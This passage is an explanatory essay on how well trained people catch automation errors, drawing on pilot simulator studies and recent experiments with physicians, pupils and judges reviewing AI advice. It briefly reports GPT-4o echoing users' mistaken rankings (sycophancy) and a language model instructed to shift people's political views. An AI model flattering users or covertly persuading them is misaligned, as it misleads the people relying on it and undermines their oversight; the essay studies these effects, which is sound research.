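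A course can teach pilots to look at the labels more often, but that may not be enough. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that looking at an indication does not guarantee understanding it, and that people may know things they did not look at directly. An employer who logs how long an overseer keeps each case on the screen has the same difficulty telling whether the overseer thought about it.

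### Recovering without finding the cause

In *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) studied what pilots do once the aircraft has left its intended path. Twelve 747 pilots flew for an hour with a co-pilot who worked for the researchers. They faced three events. Haslbeck and colleagues, summarising a 2007 article on the work, describe these as an unexpected and difficult climb instruction and two problems of mode awareness.

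Overall, the pilots completed the flight successfully, but all of them struggled at some point, and nearly all failed to diagnose the problem properly. Captains did not do better than first officers by a statistically significant margin. Nikolic and Sarter found that the design of the displays delayed detection, which let the problems grow. The pilots rarely tried to diagnose the cause, partly because of gaps in their knowledge and partly because of a lack of time. Fletcher adds that the pilots stayed in the higher levels of automation when they tried to recover, contrary to their training.

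Their catch rate is therefore high if a catch means regaining control of the aircraft, and very low if it means understanding the failure. The same was true of the 13 crews who lost their airspeed readings before Air France 447. Recovery is enough for a single flight. Similarly, an overseer who rejects a wrong credit decision without knowing why it is wrong protects that applicant, but she can't tell anyone which other decisions are likely to be wrong.

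### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams ran the experiment most directly relevant to what pilots' checks measure. They tested how 18 active 747 pilots handled emergencies in a high-fidelity simulator, including a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

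When the emergencies matched those in training, all 18 pilots responded correctly. The researchers then presented the emergencies in unfamiliar ways, and the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. According to Fletcher, responses also varied widely between pilots.

The same pilots, with the same training, looked faultless in the familiar version of the test but unreliable in the other. An examiner who used only the familiar version would have passed them all. The BEA had a similar worry about the predictable exercises Air France gave its crews.

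Even the perfect score is less conclusive than it looks. If each pilot had a 15 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all 18 would pass is

0.85¹⁸ ≈ 5%.

So results from a group of this size cannot rule out a failure rate above one in ten, even on exercises pilots know well.

Geven thought that ordinary drills don't let pilots practise recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take. Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes running them without warning.

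Researchers distinguish two reactions that could explain the poorer performance. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) describes startle as a reflex set off by something sudden and intense, such as a loud noise. It disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Sixty seconds is longer than the Air France crew had before the long stall warning.

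Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and perceives. It can begin slowly, and unlike startle, it can come from something that fails to happen, such as an autothrottle not adding power. Diarra and colleagues note that surprise lasts longer when people have to revise their understanding of the situation. Startle is unlikely to be a problem for most AI overseers, because a wrong credit decision makes no noise, but they still have to revise their view of a system that has usually been right.

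### A loss of thrust and a wrong taxi route

*Flight Simulation Scenarios for Commercial Pilot Training and Crew State Monitoring* (Comstock, Prinzel and colleagues, 2020) reports two NASA experiments that come closer to giving catch rates. In one, twelve airline captains were on approach to landing when the automation unexpectedly pulled the throttles back at about 515 feet. Eleven of the twelve (92 per cent) successfully began a go-around. With so few pilots, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 62 per cent to just under 100.

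Asiana's crew also had idle engines on approach, but their thrust levers had reached idle much earlier, while they still wanted to slow down, so the captains in the simulator had a clearer change to notice. The captains' co-pilot was also from the research team and knew what would happen, though he tried not to help too much. The simulator's control stick may have been more sensitive than the captains expected, which could have made their recoveries look rougher.

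The other NASA experiment used 13 real crews, each with a captain and a first officer from the same airline. They took off from Memphis and had to deal with a hydraulic failure, jammed flaps and a vehicle or aircraft on the runway before they landed safely. Then, with the aircraft stopped, a controller gave them a plausible but wrong taxi route. Depending on where they had left the runway, the route either crossed a runway they hadn't been cleared to cross or left out a taxiway they needed.

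The crews had a chart to check the route against, and nobody was hurrying them. Comstock and colleagues counted an error only if the crew reached the faulty part of the route without noticing the fault. About half the crews accepted the route without cross-checking it.

The taxi task resembles reviewing an AI system's output more closely than a stall does, although no automation was at fault. Two trained people received a fluent instruction from a source that is usually right, and they had the means and the time to check it. Extra time is one of the main advantages AI overseers may have over pilots, but the taxi experiment suggests people will often not use it unless prompted. The crews may have been especially inclined to relax after a difficult flight, so a fresh crew might have done better.

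### An hour of practice against startle

If qualified pilots do worse when a failure surprises them, different training might help. Mike Gillen, a United Airlines captain who also examines other pilots, tested this idea with 40 two-pilot crews (Jackman, 2017, *Training for Startle*).

About half the crews received a briefing and one hour of simulator practice in a short routine for the first moments of an emergency. They learned to put the nose on the horizon, set the power to 80 per cent, level the wings, analyse the problem and only then choose what to do. The other crews had no special training.

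Twenty crews then flew a high-altitude scenario much like Air France 447, in which the probes iced over, the automatic flight systems failed and a stall indication appeared briefly. The other 20 flew at low altitude, where bad weather, limited fuel and a landing gear warning put them under growing time pressure. Gillen's study scored each crew from 1 to 5. A score of 3 met the American standard for an airline transport pilot, and 1 meant the crew had lost the aircraft.

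| Scenario | Crews without the training | Crews with the training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High altitude | 2.67 (9 crews) | 3.72 (11 crews) | 1.05 |
| Low altitude | 2.60 (10 crews) | 3.70 (10 crews) | 1.10 |

The differences are about one and a half times the typical spread between crews with the same training, a large effect for an hour's practice. All the pilots were actively flying for a major American airline, yet without the extra training their average score was slightly below the standard for an airline captain's licence.

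All 40 crews eventually recovered, however, so counting only outcomes would give a catch rate of 100 per cent with or without the training. The scores show that some crews recovered with smaller margins than others. In the high-altitude scenario, identifying the problem mattered most to a crew's score, which fits the Air France accident.

Every pilot was a volunteer, so ordinary crews might have scored lower. The trained crews also spent an extra hour in the simulator, so it's hard to tell how much they gained from the routine and how much from the additional practice.

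### The same half hour, arranged in two ways

An experiment published in 2018 by researchers in the Netherlands came closer to separating the effect of the kind of training from the effect of the amount. Twenty airline pilots, who averaged more than 8,000 flying hours, practised in a simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type few of them had much experience with. The researchers randomly assigned the pilots to two groups of ten, then moved three of them to make the groups more alike.

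Both groups flew 14 practice runs in about half an hour. Six were take-offs with an engine failure, and eight were low passes over the runway, four with a rudder failure and four with an engine failure. The predictable group knew which failure was coming and repeated each kind several times in a row. For the unpredictable group, the researchers mixed the kinds together and varied the wind, the timing and the side of the failure. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong.

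The main test took place at an unfamiliar airport with a short runway. The right engine gradually lost most of its thrust, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Below about 80 knots, the remaining controls could not counter the uneven thrust, so a pilot who slowed down and then added power on the good engine made the aircraft roll further. To land safely, a pilot had to keep the speed high or come down steeply with little power. Both groups had practised the failures but not landing with them.

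The table gives the main results, together with those of a control test in which the airspeed display gradually became wrong after take-off.

| Measure | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Yes |
| Power on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% | Yes |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22 seconds | 21 seconds | No |
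| Average time to name the false airspeed (control test) | 118 seconds | 136 seconds | No |

Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air, and another four landed off the runway. Three of them added power when the controls stopped responding, which made matters worse.

The unpredictable group did better because its pilots used power and speed more effectively after identifying the engine failure, though they were no quicker to identify it. They also found the events easier to understand. During practice they had taken longer to identify most of the failures, so an instructor who judged the two courses by how smoothly practice went would probably have chosen the worse one.

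The control tests help to rule out other explanations. If the unpredictable group had contained better pilots, or had become used to surprises in general, it should also have dealt better with the false airspeed. In a second control test, a crosswind landing with a rudder failure that the researchers announced in advance, the groups showed no difference in manual skill. Three pilots in the unpredictable group had lost control of the ailerons during practice and may have learned from that, but the difference in landings remained significant when they were excluded.

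Each group had only ten pilots, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The difference of 70 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 27 to 86. The control test is also imprecise. Its results are compatible with the group that had unpredictable practice being about 50 seconds faster at naming the false airspeed, or 15 seconds slower, so this practice may have had some general benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

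The false airspeed test also shows how often pilots caught a fault that none of them had practised that day. Excluding one run spoiled by a simulator malfunction, 18 of 19 pilots (95 per cent) identified it, taking about two minutes on average. The display went wrong slowly and the aircraft was easy to keep flying, but in an accident a crew can have much less time.

Changing how pilots practise does not always have such a large effect. In a study for the FAA, the Dutch research organisation TNO (2022) compared two forms of stall training, Freeze and Dynamic. When a stall took them by surprise, the Freeze group tended to push the nose down more aggressively. The Dynamic group tended to be better at telling a stall from other situations. The groups differed little otherwise. TNO warned that letting pilots practise stalls at their own pace may make the exercise too unlike a real stall, where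 they cannot choose the pace.

Realism can matter for fast reactions as well. In Comstock and colleagues' experiments, pilots responded to a sudden roll in an average of 1.8 seconds when the simulator moved and 2.9 seconds when it stood still. The two groups were different pilots tested a year apart, but the result fits Bainbridge's view that people need a high-fidelity simulator to train fast responses.

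### Teaching people what to watch, or changing what they see

Better recovery techniques don't help a pilot who hasn't noticed a mode change, so NASA researchers have designed training for monitoring itself. They treat monitoring as a cycle in which pilots ask what the aircraft is doing, look for the answer and update their picture of the situation. A fixed way of scanning the instruments is easier to examine, but *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data* notes that researchers have validated only a few scan patterns, for a small set of readings.

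*The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021) examined both this training and the use of the flight director. A pilot can follow the flight director's bars accurately without checking whether they lead where the pilot wants to go, which may have happened on Air France 447. *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* (Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2021) added eye tracking to an assessment of pilots before and after the course.

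Before-and-after comparisons can be misleading, because people improve simply by using the simulator. In the Dutch experiment, both groups flew the crosswind landing more smoothly the second time, whichever kind of practice they'd had.

Another approach is to teach the autopilot's logic directly. Researchers have designed a computer tutor that gives pilots air traffic control instructions to carry out with the automation and corrects mistakes immediately. Pilots have to use their knowledge rather than recite it. The tutor could also address the faulty mental models that Sarter and Woods described.

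But both the eye-tracking experiment and Nikolic and Sarter's work found problems with the displays as well as with pilots' knowledge. To learn which matters more, researchers need to test training and displays together. Suppose they tested four groups of pilots and measured the share of mode changes each group noticed. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
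| Ordinary training | 50% | 75% |
| Extra training | 65% | 80% |

Extra training adds 15 percentage points with the old display but only 5 with the new one. For pilots with ordinary training, the new display helps more than the extra training does. If the researchers had tested only the old display, they might have concluded that 65 per cent was close to the best people can do, even though the display was part of the reason the figure wasn't higher.

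Some researchers want to teach pilots a problem-solving strategy that does not depend on the particular failure. *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* (Mohrmann and Field, 2017; revised June 2026) evaluated one such strategy with 14 Airbus crews who faced an ambiguous situation in the simulator. A general strategy would be especially valuable if it worked, because varied practice brought the Dutch pilots no clear benefit when they faced a fault unlike those they had practised.

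### How well the skills last

The Dutch researchers tested their pilots shortly after the practice, and Gillen called for research on how well pilots retain his training over longer intervals. Airline pilots may have to use their training months after receiving it, as the Air France co-pilots did.

In 2014, Casner and other colleagues tested how well airline pilots had kept their manual flying skills by having them fly with less automation and fewer warnings. Fletcher reports that the pilots' hand-flying and use of the instruments had held up reasonably well. They made more frequent and more serious errors in the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as tracking their position, planning ahead, reconfiguring the aircraft and managing failures.

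The pilots' record is hard to extend to AI overseers, because their work consists almost entirely of the kind of thinking that held up less well. The experiment did not follow the same pilots over time, so it cannot show how fast the skills decline. It does suggest that employers should not schedule refresher training by how long people remember which buttons to press.

A pilot's total experience is a poor guide to their current manual flying skill. Fletcher cites an experiment by Ebbatson and colleagues in which pilots' recent flying, not their overall experience, influenced how they handled the aircraft manually. She therefore doubts that a British proposal to give trainees 10 per cent more flight hours, with the extra hours all spent on manual flying, would solve the problem. She also infers that pilots are unlikely to know their own weaknesses well enough to direct their own practice.

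Haslbeck and colleagues note that long-haul captains have years of experience but make relatively few flights, so they get less practice than junior first officers on short routes. Hours in a logbook or on a training record can therefore make people look better prepared than they are.

Airline pilots raised the same concern when Comstock and colleagues asked them about their ordinary training. One thought nine months between sessions was too long and six had worked much better. Another complained that simulator instructors no longer taught and just had pilots repeat a procedure until it was acceptable. These are individual opinions, but if the second pilot is right, some recurrent training checks skills without doing much to maintain them.

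### How far below 100 per cent

The results below come only from experiments that allow some kind of count. Their tasks and definitions of success differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

| Who | Task | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 pilots | Emergencies in the form used in training | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| 40 crews | Startling events at high or low altitude | 40 of 40 eventually recovered (100%) |
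| 19 pilots | Identify a false airspeed reading | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| 12 captains | Go around after the throttles pull back | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| 13 crews | Notice a wrong taxi route | About half |
| 10 pilots after unpredictable practice | Land with two failures | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| 10 pilots after predictable practice | Land with two failures | 2 of 10 (20%) |

Trained pilots do fall short of 100 per cent, so the weakest claim that people draw from the accidents holds up in the simulator too. But the shortfall depends heavily on the task. Suppose a pilot catches 92 per cent of obvious failures and 50 per cent of plausible errors. If nine in ten failures are obvious, the overall catch rate is

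0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 88%,

and if only one in ten is obvious, it is about 54 per cent. The pilot's skill is the same in both cases. Many AI errors look plausible, which makes the second mixture the more relevant one for overseers, though nobody knows the true proportions for pilots or for AI systems.

The kind of training can matter just as much. In the Dutch experiment, two groups of qualified pilots each practised for half an hour in different ways, and one group was then more than four times as likely to land on the runway. The ceiling argument therefore depends heavily on its premise about the quality of training. A short, varied course with unexpected errors might help overseers more than a longer course with announced examples.

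However, the practice that helped pilots so much with the landings made no clear difference to how they handled the false airspeed, which they had not practised. Overseers whose employer keeps replacing the AI model may likewise face problems that their training doesn't help with.

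## Whether AI training changes how people oversee AI

Researchers can test the effect of training directly by training people to use an AI system, planting errors in its advice and counting how many they miss. With enough of these experiments, nobody would need to infer the effect from airline pilots. Several appeared in 2025 and 2026, but the one closest to professional oversight had no untrained group, so it didn't measure what the training achieved.

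### Forty-four physicians and three wrong answers

The computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan have run three trials with physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial on catching errors, which ran between June and August 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, a little less than one round of recurrent ground training for American airline pilots. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

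Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps.

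| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, though only three contained planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the untouched cases, the accuracy of the top diagnosis on the flawed ones was about

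2 × 76.1% − 90.5% ≈ 62%.

On that assumption, wrong advice led the physicians to miss the right diagnosis in about three out of ten flawed cases, or nearly four using the adjusted difference. This is only a rough guide to how often they caught errors, because a physician who never looked at ChatGPT's answer avoided the error without catching it, and some would have got the diagnosis wrong without any AI. But they had more than 12 minutes per case, so a lack of time like the Bangalore crew's can't be the main reason wrong advice misled them.

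### The missing untrained group

Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, concluded from the trial that automation bias isn't "an education problem", because trained physicians still followed bad advice. The trial can't support that conclusion. The researchers varied the advice and gave everyone the training, whereas the benefit of the training is

loss from wrong advice without training − loss from wrong advice with training.

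The study measured the loss only among trained physicians, who lost 14 points, so its results are equally consistent with the course having helped, had no effect or done harm. If untrained physicians would have lost 30 points, the course prevented more than half of the loss. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost 8, it made the loss worse.

Patel also describes the 14 points as a reduction caused by exposure to AI. But both groups had AI advice, so the figure measures how much worse physicians did with partly wrong advice than with good advice. It doesn't show that they would have done better on their own.

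The pilot accidents have the same limitation, because there are no untrained crews for comparison. The accidents show that trained crews still make errors, but not how many errors the training prevented.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tested 185 second-year medical students who had heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they seem not to have noticed whether its influence was good or bad. This study also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the lecture reduced the number of students the AI misled.

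A more informative trial need not be much larger. Qazi's group planned for 25 physicians in each arm, which they calculated was enough to detect a difference of 8 points. They could have given all 50 the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations but trained only half of them beforehand, offering the others the course later. Comparing the two halves' scores separately on wrong and right recommendations would then show whether training helped physicians resist errors and whether it made them reject good advice. With only three cases of each kind per physician, these separate scores would be less precise than the overall score.

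### Access to AI, and a second opinion on its advice

In the group's trial of AI access, 58 physicians with the same amount of training diagnosed cases using conventional resources, either with or without a language model. According to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, those with the model scored 71.4 per cent and those without it 42.6 per cent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups spent about the same time per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

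So on average the physicians would have scored higher by copying the model's answers. LUMS, Qazi's university, reports that they still did better than the AI in 31 per cent of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. An overseer is useful in such cases, as long as she doesn't overrule the AI when it is right.

Both groups of physicians had taken the course, so the 27.5 points measure what access to AI added for trained physicians, although the paper presents the result as evidence of a critical need for AI education. In an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to a language model made almost no difference. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access scored 76 per cent and those without it 74. The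 20-hour course might explain part of the contrast, but Qazi's physicians also had far more room to improve, because their comparison group scored only 43 per cent without AI, compared with 74 per cent in Goh's trial.

In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried to reduce automation bias by changing what physicians saw. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again wrong in three. Participants needed at least 10 hours of structured training on language models, according to *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, FindATrial's copy of the trial's registration.

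Half of the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light is more like a second reviewer's opinion on the case than a lesson. The errors may also have been unusually easy for it to catch, because the researchers planted them and the other three models had no particular reason to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the light could then be green. The result still supports improving what overseers see, as the NTSB wanted for the 777's low-speed warning. It doesn't show whether a traffic light would help more than extra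 training, or whether it would help untrained physicians as much.

### Four minutes of reading

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) varied the training by randomly assigning 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The AI-literacy text explained how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, and took about four minutes to read. The control text contained only a general introduction and took less than a minute.

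The pupils then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a real ChatGPT answer. Four answers were wrong but looked plausible. For each puzzle, the pupils had to either accept the answer or reject it and solve the puzzle themselves. The last two rows of the table apply the signal-detection model from the comparison of flying and overseeing AI, where *d′* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and *c* is the threshold for objecting.

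| | Control text | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Correct answers rejected | 19% | 37% |
| *d′* | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| *c* | 0.87 | 0.34 |

On these averages, the text made pupils more suspicious of ChatGPT but no better at telling when it was wrong. Only the increase in rejections of correct answers was statistically significant. With so few pupils, the effect on rejections of wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of 13 percentage points to an increase of 27, so the text could still have a useful benefit.

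The harm would be greater in ordinary work, where most AI output is correct. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are wrong, and people behave as these pupils did. After reading the text, they would catch about 0.7 more errors, which an employer who counted only caught errors would call a success, but they would also reject 16 more correct answers.

The pupils also had trouble with the puzzles. They received 144 wrong answers in all and rejected 69, but chose the correct solution after only 22 of those rejections (32 per cent), not much better than guessing among their four options. They were in the position Bainbridge described, checking answers they couldn't work out themselves, so a maths lesson might have helped them more than a lesson about AI.

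### Practice in questioning answers

A two-hour workshop in a French school had better results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*) taught pupils aged 13 to 15 how language models work and fail. The pupils then practised in small groups by predicting whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, trying it, judging the answer and revising the prompt if necessary.

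Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 from classes that hadn't taken the workshop used a chatbot to solve six science problems unlike anything in the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils didn't know that half of the prompts lacked information the chatbot needed.

People who attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent among the others. Both groups accepted good prompts about equally often, so the attendees hadn't just become more suspicious of prompts in general. After accepting a poor prompt, attendees asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final work scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3.

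The workshop differed from the Estonian text in length, method and the age of the pupils, so we can't attribute the result to the practice alone. Clerc and colleagues also assigned whole classes by timetable, so the workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test. But the result fits the simulator experiments, in which people did better after varied practice than after predictable drills. It also shows some transfer of training, though only over two days.

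Overseers sometimes have to catch AI errors that their own mistakes helped cause. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 adults ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. The more wrong items people had in their first ranking, the more wrong items GPT-4o recommended. A physician who mentions a mistaken hunch to a chatbot might get it back in what looks like independent advice.

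Everyone in this experiment watched a video on AI literacy that explained sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. One group then learned general prompting techniques, while the other learned to keep their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence. After the second group's lesson, GPT-4o was less likely to put the user's wrong items in exactly the same positions, but it repeated as many of them as before, and the group's final rankings were no more accurate than the first group's. Because both groups watched the video, the experiment can't show whether it helped.

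### Warnings before the task

Short warnings have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a brief text helped. In one, telling people that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In the other, a five-minute AI-literacy text reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice.

The largest recent result concerns persuasion. In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a language model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a warning that such models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side. The warning cut the shift in people's attitudes by about 48 per cent, though the pooled reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

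The warning had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI. But the model tried to persuade people in every conversation, so resisting it always counted as success. Orchinik and Rand therefore couldn't tell whether warned people would also resist a model giving them accurate information. The Estonian pupils made that mistake more often after their lesson. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

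Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested distrust of AI advice in a task with right and wrong answers. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* reports that people classified images using AI advice that the researchers deliberately made worse during the experiment. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

These results are compatible because someone who learns that a chatbot has been told to change her mind can discount everything it says on the subject, while someone who learns only that an AI system is sometimes wrong still has to work out when. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will send a bare notice about automation bias, which would be a warning of the second, less helpful kind.

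### Experience and confidence

Professional experience helps people resist wrong AI advice, but not enough to rely on. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product look credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

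Experience therefore added about 26 correct readings per 100 flawed cases, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of those cases wrong. This difference comes from professional experience rather than AI training, so it does not directly measure what a course can do. But the ten correct suggestions at the start resemble a product demonstration, which is how many people first learn about an AI system they will have to oversee.

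Knowing more about AI may also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those with higher AI literacy overestimated by more. The finding is correlational, so people who already know a lot about AI may be more confident for other reasons, and a course might not have the same effect. When Puppart and Aru assigned the AI-literacy text at random, pupils who read it felt better informed about how ChatGPT works but were no more confident in their answers.

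Feeling better informed is weak evidence that a course has worked. In the French school, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI were almost uncorrelated with their scores on the tasks (0.01). Changes in trust can also mislead. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned about AI by playing the part of a language model in training, while 133 did a control activity. The role-players reported higher AI literacy afterwards. Their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70, but the control group's trust also fell, from 4.91 to 4.54, perhaps because both activities discussed AI's limitations. An employer who surveyed only its own trainees, before and after, would have attributed the whole drop to the role-play.

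### Judges in their own courts

Only one of these experiments tested professionals in their real work. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomised 1,559 Pakistani trial judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, an AI assistant built for those courts, with training tailored to it. The second got AI access with general training on technology and law, and the third got the general training without AI. Only about a quarter of the judges had used a language model before, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

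Ash (2025), presenting an earlier version of the project, described the training as a nine-hour course on the tool's capabilities and limits. Judges given both AI access and the tailored training were more likely to adopt the tool. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that the technology combined with suitable training increased the number of cases resolved by 6.3 per cent, with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments.

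This design separates the effect of the tailored course from the effect of having AI, which the physicians' trials could not do. The quality of the work held up, which is encouraging, but quality doesn't measure the share of JudgeGPT's errors that the judges caught. They may have caught the errors, or JudgeGPT may have made few that mattered. Adoption also increased, and heavier use of a system can cancel the benefit of better checking.

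The table sets out the main experiments by the length of the training.

| Training | People | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning | 3,208 American adults | No warning | AI shifted attitudes about half as much |
| Four-minute text | 36 Estonian pupils | General text | More correct advice rejected; no significant change for wrong advice |
| Two videos, one on sycophancy-specific prompting | 60 adults | Two videos, one on general prompting | No difference in final accuracy |
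| One lecture | 185 medical students | None | With AI, 65 improved and 26 got worse |
| Two-hour workshop | 116 French pupils | Classes without the workshop | Better questioning of the chatbot; 11.4 against 10.3 out of 20 |
| Nine-hour course | 1,559 judges (all groups) | General training, with or without AI | Greater adoption of the tool |
| At least 10 hours | 72 physicians | None without training | Case-specific cues added 7.6 points |
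| 20 hours | 58 physicians | None without training | Access to AI added 27.5 points |
| 20 hours | 44 physicians | None without training | Errors in half the cases cost 14.0 points |

The physicians were professionals too, but they worked on written cases with no patient waiting. The Estonian pupils, the adults in the survival task and the Americans who read the warning did their tasks in the same session as the lesson, and the French pupils did theirs two days later. The Air France co-pilots needed their airspeed exercise months after doing it, but none of these experiments measured whether people catch more AI errors months after a course.
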